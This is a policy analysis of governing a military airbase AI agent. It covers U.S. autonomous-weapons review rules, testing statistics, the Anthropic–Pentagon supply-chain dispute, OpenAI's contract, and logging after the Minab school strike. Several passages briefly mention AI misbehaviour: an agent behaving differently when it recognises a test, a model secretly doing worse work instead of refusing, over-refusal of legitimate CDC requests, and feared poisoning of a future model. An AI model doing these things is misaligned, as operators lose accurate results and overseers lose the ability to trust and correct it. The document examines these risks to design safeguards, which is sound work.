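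Suppose the lawyers reviewed the airbase agent in January, and the supplier updates it every month. By July the base is running software that no lawyer has reviewed. An agent that learns on duty raises the same problem, even though nobody decides to change it. The simplest answer is to freeze the software between reviews, but that would slow the base's response to new enemy drones. The lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. For example, they might let the supplier add new models of attack drone to the agent's library but not alter the rule for when to fire.

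Ten updates may each look trivial compared with the previous version but together produce a different weapon, so reviewers should compare each new version with the last one that lawyers examined. A review can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change, for instance if someone builds houses under the drones' usual approach.

### The American approval procedure

The U.S. Department of Defense publishes its procedure in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". That judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, as well as about each shot.

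The 2023 revision kept this standard from the 2012 directive. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that changing the standard would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around the phrase.

The standard sets no minimum level of judgment, but other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time or geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could choose a very large area and a very long time.

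An autonomous weapon that is not exempt goes through a senior review in two stages:

1. Before formal development, three officials must approve the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They verify that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that there are plans for testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
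2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. The three then verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand and deactivate it, that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that the full legal review is complete.

The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

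Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against objects, in urgent or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

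The airbase interceptor would probably fall into the second group. However, that exemption covers only "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", so leaving the interceptor on automatic for every passing drone would stretch the exemption. The operator must also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and probably couldn't if the missile hits six seconds after the alert. The exemption could also endanger people in aircraft, because it allows attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, and Scharre gives aircraft as an example. The commander therefore needs her own rule against automatic fire at anything large enough to carry a person.

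Exempt weapons still need legal review and testing. Testers must examine the hardware and software, try the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it, look for unexpected behaviour and attack its computer systems. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Once the weapon is fielded, the armed service must test further changes to make sure they do not weaken critical safety features.

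The directive doesn't set a pass mark for these tests. The 2012 version required them to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Under the new definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. That is reasonable, since any weapon that fires can hit the wrong target. But somebody still has to choose the acceptable level.

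The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Any one of the four officials involved in the review can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text required three officials to request it together. The U.S. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to its defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

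Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that either no weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the revision.

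### Revising the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, but by early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It leaves unclear whether the senior review counts as an unnecessary barrier. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that cutting safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident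 so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He gives no evidence that any enemy plans this, but asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the risk.

Congress may write part of the procedure into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would make the senior review a legal requirement, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by reissuing the directive. The bill would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The bill would also give an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's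 rules would pass.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

A new US military command could put more pressure on the approval procedure. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026). It would bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters with "service-like authorities", presumably including some of the powers the Army and Navy have to buy equipment and train people.

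A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. In a memo of 30 November, its leaders planned to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but Vincent reports that, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if the legislation does not pass.

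Nothing announced so far transfers the senior review to this command or changes its conditions, but weapons could need reviewing more often. Hegseth wants soldiers and engineers to adapt equipment together in fast cycles, with more decisions made close to the front. A unit that rewrites a drone's targeting software every few weeks will have to decide each time whether the change is substantial enough for a new review. The unit will have an obvious reason to say no, so someone outside it should decide.

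### Choosing the limits

Limiting the firing area protects people outside it, provided the commander allows for debris. Suppose the interceptor hits a drone 150 metres up that is flying at 60 metres a second. The wreckage takes about 5.5 seconds to fall and, ignoring air resistance, lands some 330 metres further on. If there are houses under the drone's path, the firing area must end at least that far short of them, and it may have to end much further away in case a missile misses.

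Limiting duration reduces the number of harmless aircraft the agent encounters. If twelve civilian drones pass the base each day at random times, the agent will meet about one drone for every six twenty-minute periods in automatic mode. Over a month in automatic mode, it will meet about 360. A timer should end automatic mode, because a busy supervisor may forget to.

Target types should be narrow enough to test. "Four known models of attack drone" is much easier to test than "hostile aircraft", although the agent will then leave any new model to a person. The commander might also require the drone to be heading towards the base, so that one crossing the far edge of the zone does not count as a target.

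She can choose the kind of force as well as the amount. Jamming a drone's radio link may avoid an explosion, but the drone may crash or fly on, and jamming could also affect the hospital's drones. A cap on missiles is useful because software repeats its mistakes. If the agent mistakes one gull for an attack drone, it may do the same with the rest of the flock. But an enemy who knows that the agent stops after four shots could send four cheap decoys first. The agent should therefore return to approval mode after the fourth shot, with the supervisor ready to take over.

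An agent should need more evidence before it takes an action that is harder to undo. It can disconnect a laptop on a fairly weak suspicion if an operator will review the disconnection within half an hour. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so a launch needs much stronger evidence, even when the alerts in both cases show the same confidence score.

The commander must also decide what the agent does if it loses contact with its supervisor. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets in that situation. The 2023 text has no separate rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires an operator to select the targets. Holding fire is the safest default for people nearby, but it gives an enemy a reason to jam the link before attacking. At a fixed base, a buried cable between the supervisor and the launcher is a better solution.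 If the cable fails too, the interceptor holds fire, and the base relies on its shelters and on manually aimed weapons.

Anyone on the shift should be able to tighten a limit immediately. Widening one is riskier, because the people who want it wider are often frightened or in a hurry. At the airbase, only the commander can widen a limit, and only within what the officials approved. The agent must have no way to change its own limits. The commander can test and approve a second group of settings for a swarm in advance, so that a supervisor at 3 a.m. chooses from existing settings instead of inventing new ones.

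The directive sets a similar restriction at a higher level, requiring the senior commanders in charge of US operations to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for a non-exempt purpose without senior approval. The airbase commander, for example, could not herself authorise the interceptor to fire at people climbing the fence.

### Firing at missiles and at people

Navies have used automatic guns such as the American Phalanx against incoming missiles since about 1980. Few people object, partly because so little civilian traffic flies that fast. A missile also has nobody aboard and cannot surrender, the crew may have only seconds to respond, and people on the ship may die if nobody fires. The gun has a short range, and a crew close by can turn it off.

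Almost none of this applies to attacks on people. A sensor can't reliably tell whether someone near the fence is a lawful target, and a person on foot usually takes minutes to reach anything important, which gives a guard time to decide. American policy partly reflects this distinction. The directive's exemptions for defending bases and ships don't cover autonomous weapons that select people as targets, though it doesn't ban those weapons.

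Even defensive guns have hit the wrong target. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing, although the gun's task was simple and it faced no adversary. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Drones are harder to identify than missiles. Sixty metres a second, about 216 kilometres an hour, is an ordinary speed for a light aircraft, so speed alone won't show that something is an attack drone. The long record of anti-missile guns is therefore weak evidence for letting the airbase interceptor fire by itself. The commander can strengthen her case by allowing automatic fire only when the situation resembles missile defence, with several drones flying at the base together and no civilian flights due.

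### Acting on the base's own network and on others

Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the directive leaves out cyber systems because other policies already govern them. The commander must therefore get approval for the agent's network functions under those policies. Her own limits should depend on whether the base can undo an action and whether the effects stay on the base's equipment.

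Disconnecting a laptop, suspending an account and blocking an address at the firewall are usually easy to reverse. But wiping a disk, even on the base's own machine, may destroy the only copy of a file or the evidence of who broke in, so the agent should disconnect the machine and leave the wiping to a person.

Many small, reversible actions can together be hard to reverse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The repair was simple, but on many machines a technician had to do it by hand. If the airbase agent wrongly disconnected every computer at once, it might also cut off the tools the operator needed to reconnect them. The commander could let it disconnect up to twenty machines an hour, require it to ask before going further, and keep one administrator's computer beyond its reach.

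Defenders can also harm people outside the networks they are protecting. In 2014 Microsoft got a court order to take over internet domains belonging to the company No-IP, because criminals were using them to control malicious software. The takeover also cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers, even though Microsoft had lawyers and time to prepare. An agent striking back at a server in seconds would have no lawyers and no time to prepare.

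The airbase agent therefore gets no authority to enter, scan or disable anyone else's computers. The commander should also check who else depends on the base's own equipment, because switching off one of the base's routers could cut off a nearby village's internet connection.

### What 600 clean tests are worth

Suppose the supplier tests the agent's drone classifier 600 times and its network classifier 600 times, and neither makes a mistake. That sounds close to perfect. But if a classifier's true error rate is p, its chance of getting through 600 independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^600. The highest error rate that would still give it a 5% chance of doing so comes from:

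(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

This is an error rate of 0.5%. Statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of error-free trials, and 3/600 gives the same answer. If the true rate were above 0.5%, the classifier would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors in 600 trials. In that sense, the base can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. The true rate may be far lower, but 600 trials are too few to establish that.

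If each classifier makes 4,000 classifications a month, an error rate of 0.5% means an average of 20 errors. That is tolerable for the network because even if every error disconnects a working laptop that takes 15 minutes to restore, the base loses five hours of work a month. The clinic and the control tower are not at risk because the agent must ask before disconnecting them.

Twenty errors a month would be intolerable if each one launched a missile. Some errors would be attack drones labelled as harmless, but the tests don't show how many. Suppose the commander would accept no more than one wrong label in ten years of continuous use. The agent would make 480,000 classifications in that time, so she would need about 1.44 million trials without an error. At 600 trials a day, the testing would take more than six and a half years.

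Limits on use can achieve much of what testing cannot. At 4,000 classifications a month, the agent averages fewer than two every twenty minutes. If the commander allows automatic fire for only three twenty-minute periods a month, the agent will make, on average, fewer than six classifications a month while it can fire by itself. Even at an error rate of 0.5%, that is about one error every three years. Errors could be more frequent than this, because an attack would bring more drones than an average period. The ban on firing at anything large enough to carry a person should make an error less likely to kill someone.

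These figures depend on how the supplier ran the tests. If the 600 trials were images from only 20 flights, they are closer to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. If only 60 of the 600 trials showed hospital drones, the upper bound for those drones is about 5%. The commander should also find out how many sets of trials the supplier ran. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing any one set of 600 trials, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen sets.

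The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Snow, a new camera or a software update can raise the error rate without anyone noticing. The error rate can also be higher in operation than in testing if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

An enemy can do even more damage by deliberately looking for the agent's mistakes. Suppose an enemy discovers that the agent mistakes any drone with white wings for a gull. It can then paint all its drones white, and the agent will misidentify every one. Repeating the original 600 trials would still produce a perfect score, because none of them included a white drone. The base therefore also needs new tests, run by people trying to fool the agent, whenever a sensor changes or a new enemy tactic is reported.

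Errors in operation provide further evidence. If the network classifier's true error rate is 0.5%, there is only about a 2% chance of 30 or more errors in a month. Thirty wrong disconnections in a month would therefore be a good reason to withdraw permission without waiting for an explanation.

### Permissions at the airbase

The numbers in this table are invented. Another base would need its own.

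| Function | What the agent may do | Limits | If it loses contact | Withdraw permission if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Choose its own route | Inside the fence, at walking pace near people | Stops and turns on its lights | It leaves the area or hits something |
| Classify intruders | Label people and alert a guard | Cannot trigger any use of force | Stores its labels while guards watch the fence | It misses an intruder in a planted test |
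| Classify drones | Label drones and alert the supervisor | Only with sensors that testers have checked | Stores its labels while an operator watches the radar | It labels a known friendly drone as hostile |
| Fire an interceptor, approval mode | Recommend a launch | The supervisor must have at least 15 seconds and a separate source of information | Holds fire | The supervisor fails a planted-error test |
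| Fire an interceptor, automatic mode | Fire at four known models of attack drone | Massed attacks only; 20 minutes, three times a month; marked zone; four missiles; nothing large enough to carry a person | Holds fire | It breaks any limit, or its test results are out of date |
| Isolate the network | Disconnect machines and block addresses | 20 machines an hour; must ask before cutting off the clinic, the tower or shared equipment | Continues up to the hourly cap | It makes 30 wrong disconnections in a month, or cuts off one protected system |
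| Report | Write the log | Can add entries but not alter them | Stores entries and sends them later | An entry contradicts an independent record; suspend firing as well |
| Use lethal force on an intruder | Nothing | A guard decides | Does not apply | No permission to withdraw |
| Strike back at another network | Nothing | The base refers the matter to higher authority | Does not apply | No permission to withdraw |

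Anyone who sees that a withdrawal condition has been met can tell the supervisor to suspend the function, and the supervisor must do so at once. Only the commander can restore it, after someone has found the cause and repeated the relevant tests. If the fix falls outside what the lawyers or officials approved, it must go back to them too.

Withdrawing a permission during a war may leave the base without its fastest defence, so the team should practise each function without the agent every month. If nobody remembers how to watch the radar or disconnect a laptop by hand, the commander may leave a faulty agent running because she has nothing to replace it with.

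## When the developer restricts military use

The company that made an agent's AI model can narrow what the agent may do, as can government lawyers, senior officials and the base commander. Suppose the airbase agent's supplier built it on another company's language model, and that company forbids using the model in fully autonomous weapons. Even if the commander has every official approval for automatic mode, the ministry could be in breach of contract as soon as a supervisor switches it on.

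### How a developer can limit a model

A developer can write limits into a contract, often by requiring the customer to accept a usage policy. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run separate programs, called filters, that check requests and answers and may block them. It can also control where the model runs. If the developer offers the model only through a connection to a data centre, a customer cannot load it onto a drone.

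| Limit | Who can lift it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | The developer, or both sides by agreement | The customer; the developer only if it can see records of use |
| Training | The developer, by supplying a new model; also anyone with enough access to alter the model | Whoever reads the model's answers |
| Filters | Whoever runs them | Whoever receives their alerts |
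| Where the model runs | The developer, or anyone else who has a copy of the model | Whoever runs the computers |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how such limits worked for Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. A monitoring program gave each request a risk score but couldn't block any requests. Anthropic couldn't see the scores, so it probably would never have found out if an officer had used Claude to choose targets for an autonomous drone.

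Limits built into a model can also stop people doing legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Department of Defense, also known since 2025 as the Department of War, adopted Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 it wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two restrictions, one on autonomous weapons and one on domestic surveillance.

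Anthropic objected to weapons use mainly on grounds of reliability, saying in a statement on 26 February 2026 that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". It also objected to surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to weapons, but they would strengthen the legal objection to surveillance.

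On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. According to the radio station WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide on the disputed uses. But a later secretary could abandon a spokesman's assurance much more easily than a contract term.

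Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

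Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful uses for national security apart from the two exceptions.

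The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Two days earlier Michael had signed the four-page memo that called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable national security threat.

### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. Both let the government exclude a supplier that creates a supply chain risk. The older one, section 3252, defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

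Anthropic won the California case about that statute. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that nearly all of them were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also said that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

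Evidence about the technology was important in Lin's ruling. Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But no one disputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The department then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many other defence software suppliers could do the same, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

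The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because it concerned a 2018 law on procurement security. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts from managing how the department gets AI during a war.

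On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use presented a national security risk covered by the statute. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had already argued that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". That explains how one can be lawful and the other unlawful, but the disagreement about the evidence remains, since Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

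On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the court reverses this ruling too.

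The cases are about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether developers should set limits on military use at all.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI made its own deal with the department on the day Hegseth announced the designation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines", one of which bars using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The contract wording OpenAI published is much narrower. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

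That clause adds little to existing rules. It forbids OpenAI's model from directing a weapon only if another rule requires human control of that weapon, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack.

The rules could also change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen its limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this appears to be wrong, citing the published wording and long-standing Supreme Court precedent. The wording gives them some support, because the sentence about testing weapons refers to the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions no date. This matters because the White House has ordered a revision of the directive.

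On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. The new text prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. It announced no similar addition on weapons.

OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, it runs and updates its own filters, and its security-cleared staff work with the department. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. That may be true of a drone that loses its radio link, but the airbase interceptor is connected to its controls by a buried cable and could take instructions from a model in a data centre. A cloud model could also choose targets and send the coordinates to a weapon. The filters are a better safeguard than cloud-only deployment because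 they give OpenAI a chance to notice a breach, which Anthropic did not have.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every developer set its own rules, a headquarters using models from five developers might also have to follow five private codes of conduct.

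Anthropic replied in early March that operational decisions are the military's role and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A company that won't sell a product for one purpose does not stop the government from buying a different product, and the department did buy one. The democratic argument would be stronger if only one company could supply the technology, or if all the leading developers refused the same use, because those companies would then in effect be making defence policy.

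The department also worried that a supplier's veto could fail troops in combat. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is smaller with a ban that planners know about in advance, because they can work around it. A limit that requires a telephone call is much more dangerous, because a supervisor with 30 seconds to decide about a drone cannot wait for a company to answer. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for any exception to a red line.

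If Michael's account is right, an absolute ban would have been safer for troops than a ban with exceptions granted by telephone. But the worry about a supplier's veto applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures and can update its filters while the department is using the model. Anthropic could do nothing to a model once it was deployed. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, but it accepted a supplier with more technical power to interrupt its work.

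Amodei based his case for setting limits partly on Anthropic's knowledge of its models. He told the department in January that the company's proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer has usually run many tests that a buyer hasn't seen. However, Anthropic's own audits did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave in later cybersecurity exercises. This failure is a good reason for caution about weapons, but it also casts doubt on a developer's ability to tell which uses are safe. Anthropic also could not see how the department used Claude, so the department probably knew more about how Claude performed in the field.

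The argument about gaps in the law is stronger. OpenAI and the department added a clause about purchased personal data, which suggests that "lawful" alone had left people in doubt. The department can also rewrite the directive that is the main American policy on autonomous weapons, and can waive the senior review it requires. Even clear rules may go unenforced, since few outsiders see classified operations and armed forces rarely punish their own members.

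Congress should fill these gaps, but in the meantime a contract can limit a use if the buyer agrees. A developer's limits are still a poor substitute for law. The company can drop them when it wants a contract, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions, and another company may never adopt them.

None of this required the department to accept Anthropic's terms. A writer for the legal website Lawfare thought that Claude did raise concerns about supplier reliability from the government's perspective, but that the designation went beyond what the statute allowed. Ending the contract would have dealt with most of those concerns without threatening the company's other business.

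### Who answers for a permitted use

A developer that forbids some uses because its model is unreliable implies that the model is reliable enough for the uses it allows. Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare but permitted offensive cyber operations, so a customer could reasonably assume that the company thought Claude was fit for cyber operations. If Anthropic had known of a serious fault in how Claude carried out those operations and not mentioned it, the company would share the blame for the results.

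The developer would not be to blame for every bad decision within the permitted uses. Anthropic had no way of knowing what an officer asked Claude on a particular night. A developer's responsibility should grow with what it can see and control, so OpenAI has taken on more responsibility. If its cleared staff did nothing after noticing that a unit was using the model to produce target lists that nobody checked, OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance.

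A developer that accepts "any lawful use" lets the government decide what to use the model for, and the government must then answer for that decision. The developer is still responsible for faults it knew about. If it knows that its model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, it cannot excuse its silence on the grounds that attacking a troop carrier would have been lawful. American law may still protect it from having to pay damages, as it often protects military contractors.

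The phrase also makes it easier for each side to blame the other. After a bad strike, the officer can say the developer allowed this kind of use, while the developer can say it allowed only lawful uses and this one was unlawful. Nobody may ever settle whether the strike was lawful. Outsiders will also find it hard to check what the two sides agreed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get records of military AI contracts.

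### What to settle in the contract

**Permitted functions.** A contract that bans "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves it unclear whether the airbase interceptor may fire by itself, because the interceptor targets drones but could kill someone on the ground. The contract should list the permitted functions, modes and types of target, as the commander's table of permissions does. It should also name who settles doubtful cases and require them to do so before an operation.

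The developer should not be able to replace a model or change a filter without the buyer's consent. A stricter filter can make the agent fail even if the model is unchanged. The buyer needs time to test each new version, the right to keep using the old one during testing, and a list of the faults the developer knows about.

**Access to logs.** The developer needs some access to the logs to tell whether the buyer is keeping to the contract, but full access would reveal military secrets. As a compromise, a security-cleared inspector whom both sides accept could examine a sample and tell the developer only whether there was a breach. The buyer should control the full logs and be able to give them to investigators after the contract ends.

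The developer should disclose what it has trained the model to refuse and what its filters block. When the agent refuses a task, it should tell the operator at once, log the refusal and hand the task to a person. The contract should forbid the developer from making the model secretly do worse work instead of refusing, because an operator can respond to an open refusal but may not notice deliberately poor work.

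**Withdrawal.** Replacing a supplier takes a long time. In early March the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which ended at the start of September, but the work was still unfinished on 11 September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A contract should therefore require either side to give at least as much notice as a replacement would take, and should let the buyer run the last approved version throughout the notice period. With a cloud model, the developer or the data centre's operator may be able to cut off the service whatever the contract requires, so the airbase should give such a model only functions that its staff could take over by hand the same night.

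## Keeping records and investigating harm: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using AI to help choose targets that day. Accounts conflict on whether AI contributed to the mistake, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

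### What an investigator needs

To work out who is responsible for a death, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person knew and what each program did. People forget, and the software may have changed since, so at the airbase the investigator has to answer most of these questions from the log alone.

| Question | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| What orders did the agent have? | The instructions, limits and mode in force, with who set them and when |
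| Which data and software did it use? | The software version and a copy of the sensor data, maps and lists, with the date someone last checked each one |
| What did it recommend? | Its label, its confidence score and any warnings it gave |
| What did the supervisor see, and for how long? | A recording of her screen, when the alert appeared, what she opened and when she decided |
| Who approved? | A name, a time and a reason, with any objection from someone else |
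| Who can read the log? | The people with access, and each occasion on which one of them opened it |

The log needs a copy of the data because a reference may lead to a newer version. If the supplier corrects the list of friendly drones before an investigator opens it, the investigator won't see the error. The log should also record "last opened" and "last checked" as separate dates, since people can open an entry without checking it against anything.

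The log should also record checks that found nothing. If the agent shot down a hospital drone without warning, the investigator needs to know whether the agent searched for the hospital's code and found none, or never searched.

Errors often arise long before an agent recommends anything. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by a group that monitors civilian harm, divides AI-assisted targeting into six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike, and assessment. A log that began at selection would not record mistakes made in the first three stages.

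The people whose actions most need explaining often control the records. The airbase's network operator keeps the log but works for the commander, so a second copy should go automatically to an office outside the commander's chain of command, and nobody should be able to delete it after a death. But an enemy who stole the recordings could learn how the agent works, and supervisors who are constantly recorded may worry more about protecting themselves than about deciding well. The base could reduce both problems by erasing recordings after 90 days if nobody has reported harm, although a family in a war zone may need longer to complain.

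Existing rules require less than this. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI call for data sources and methods that its staff can audit, but not for a record of each decision. The European Union's 2024 AI Act is more detailed about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. These systems must log when someone used them, which reference database they searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. But the Act exempts military systems. The US Senate's draft defence bill would require weapons to record how they selected targets, though it isn't clear whether this would cover software that only recommends targets to people.

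### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a compound of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that it was separated from the compound between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the building got three public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says the work ended in 2017 and describes a 2018 satellite image showing a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, but takes most of these details from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

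The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the US military's main target database, still listed the building as part of the base. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool not connected to that database, so the information never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry.

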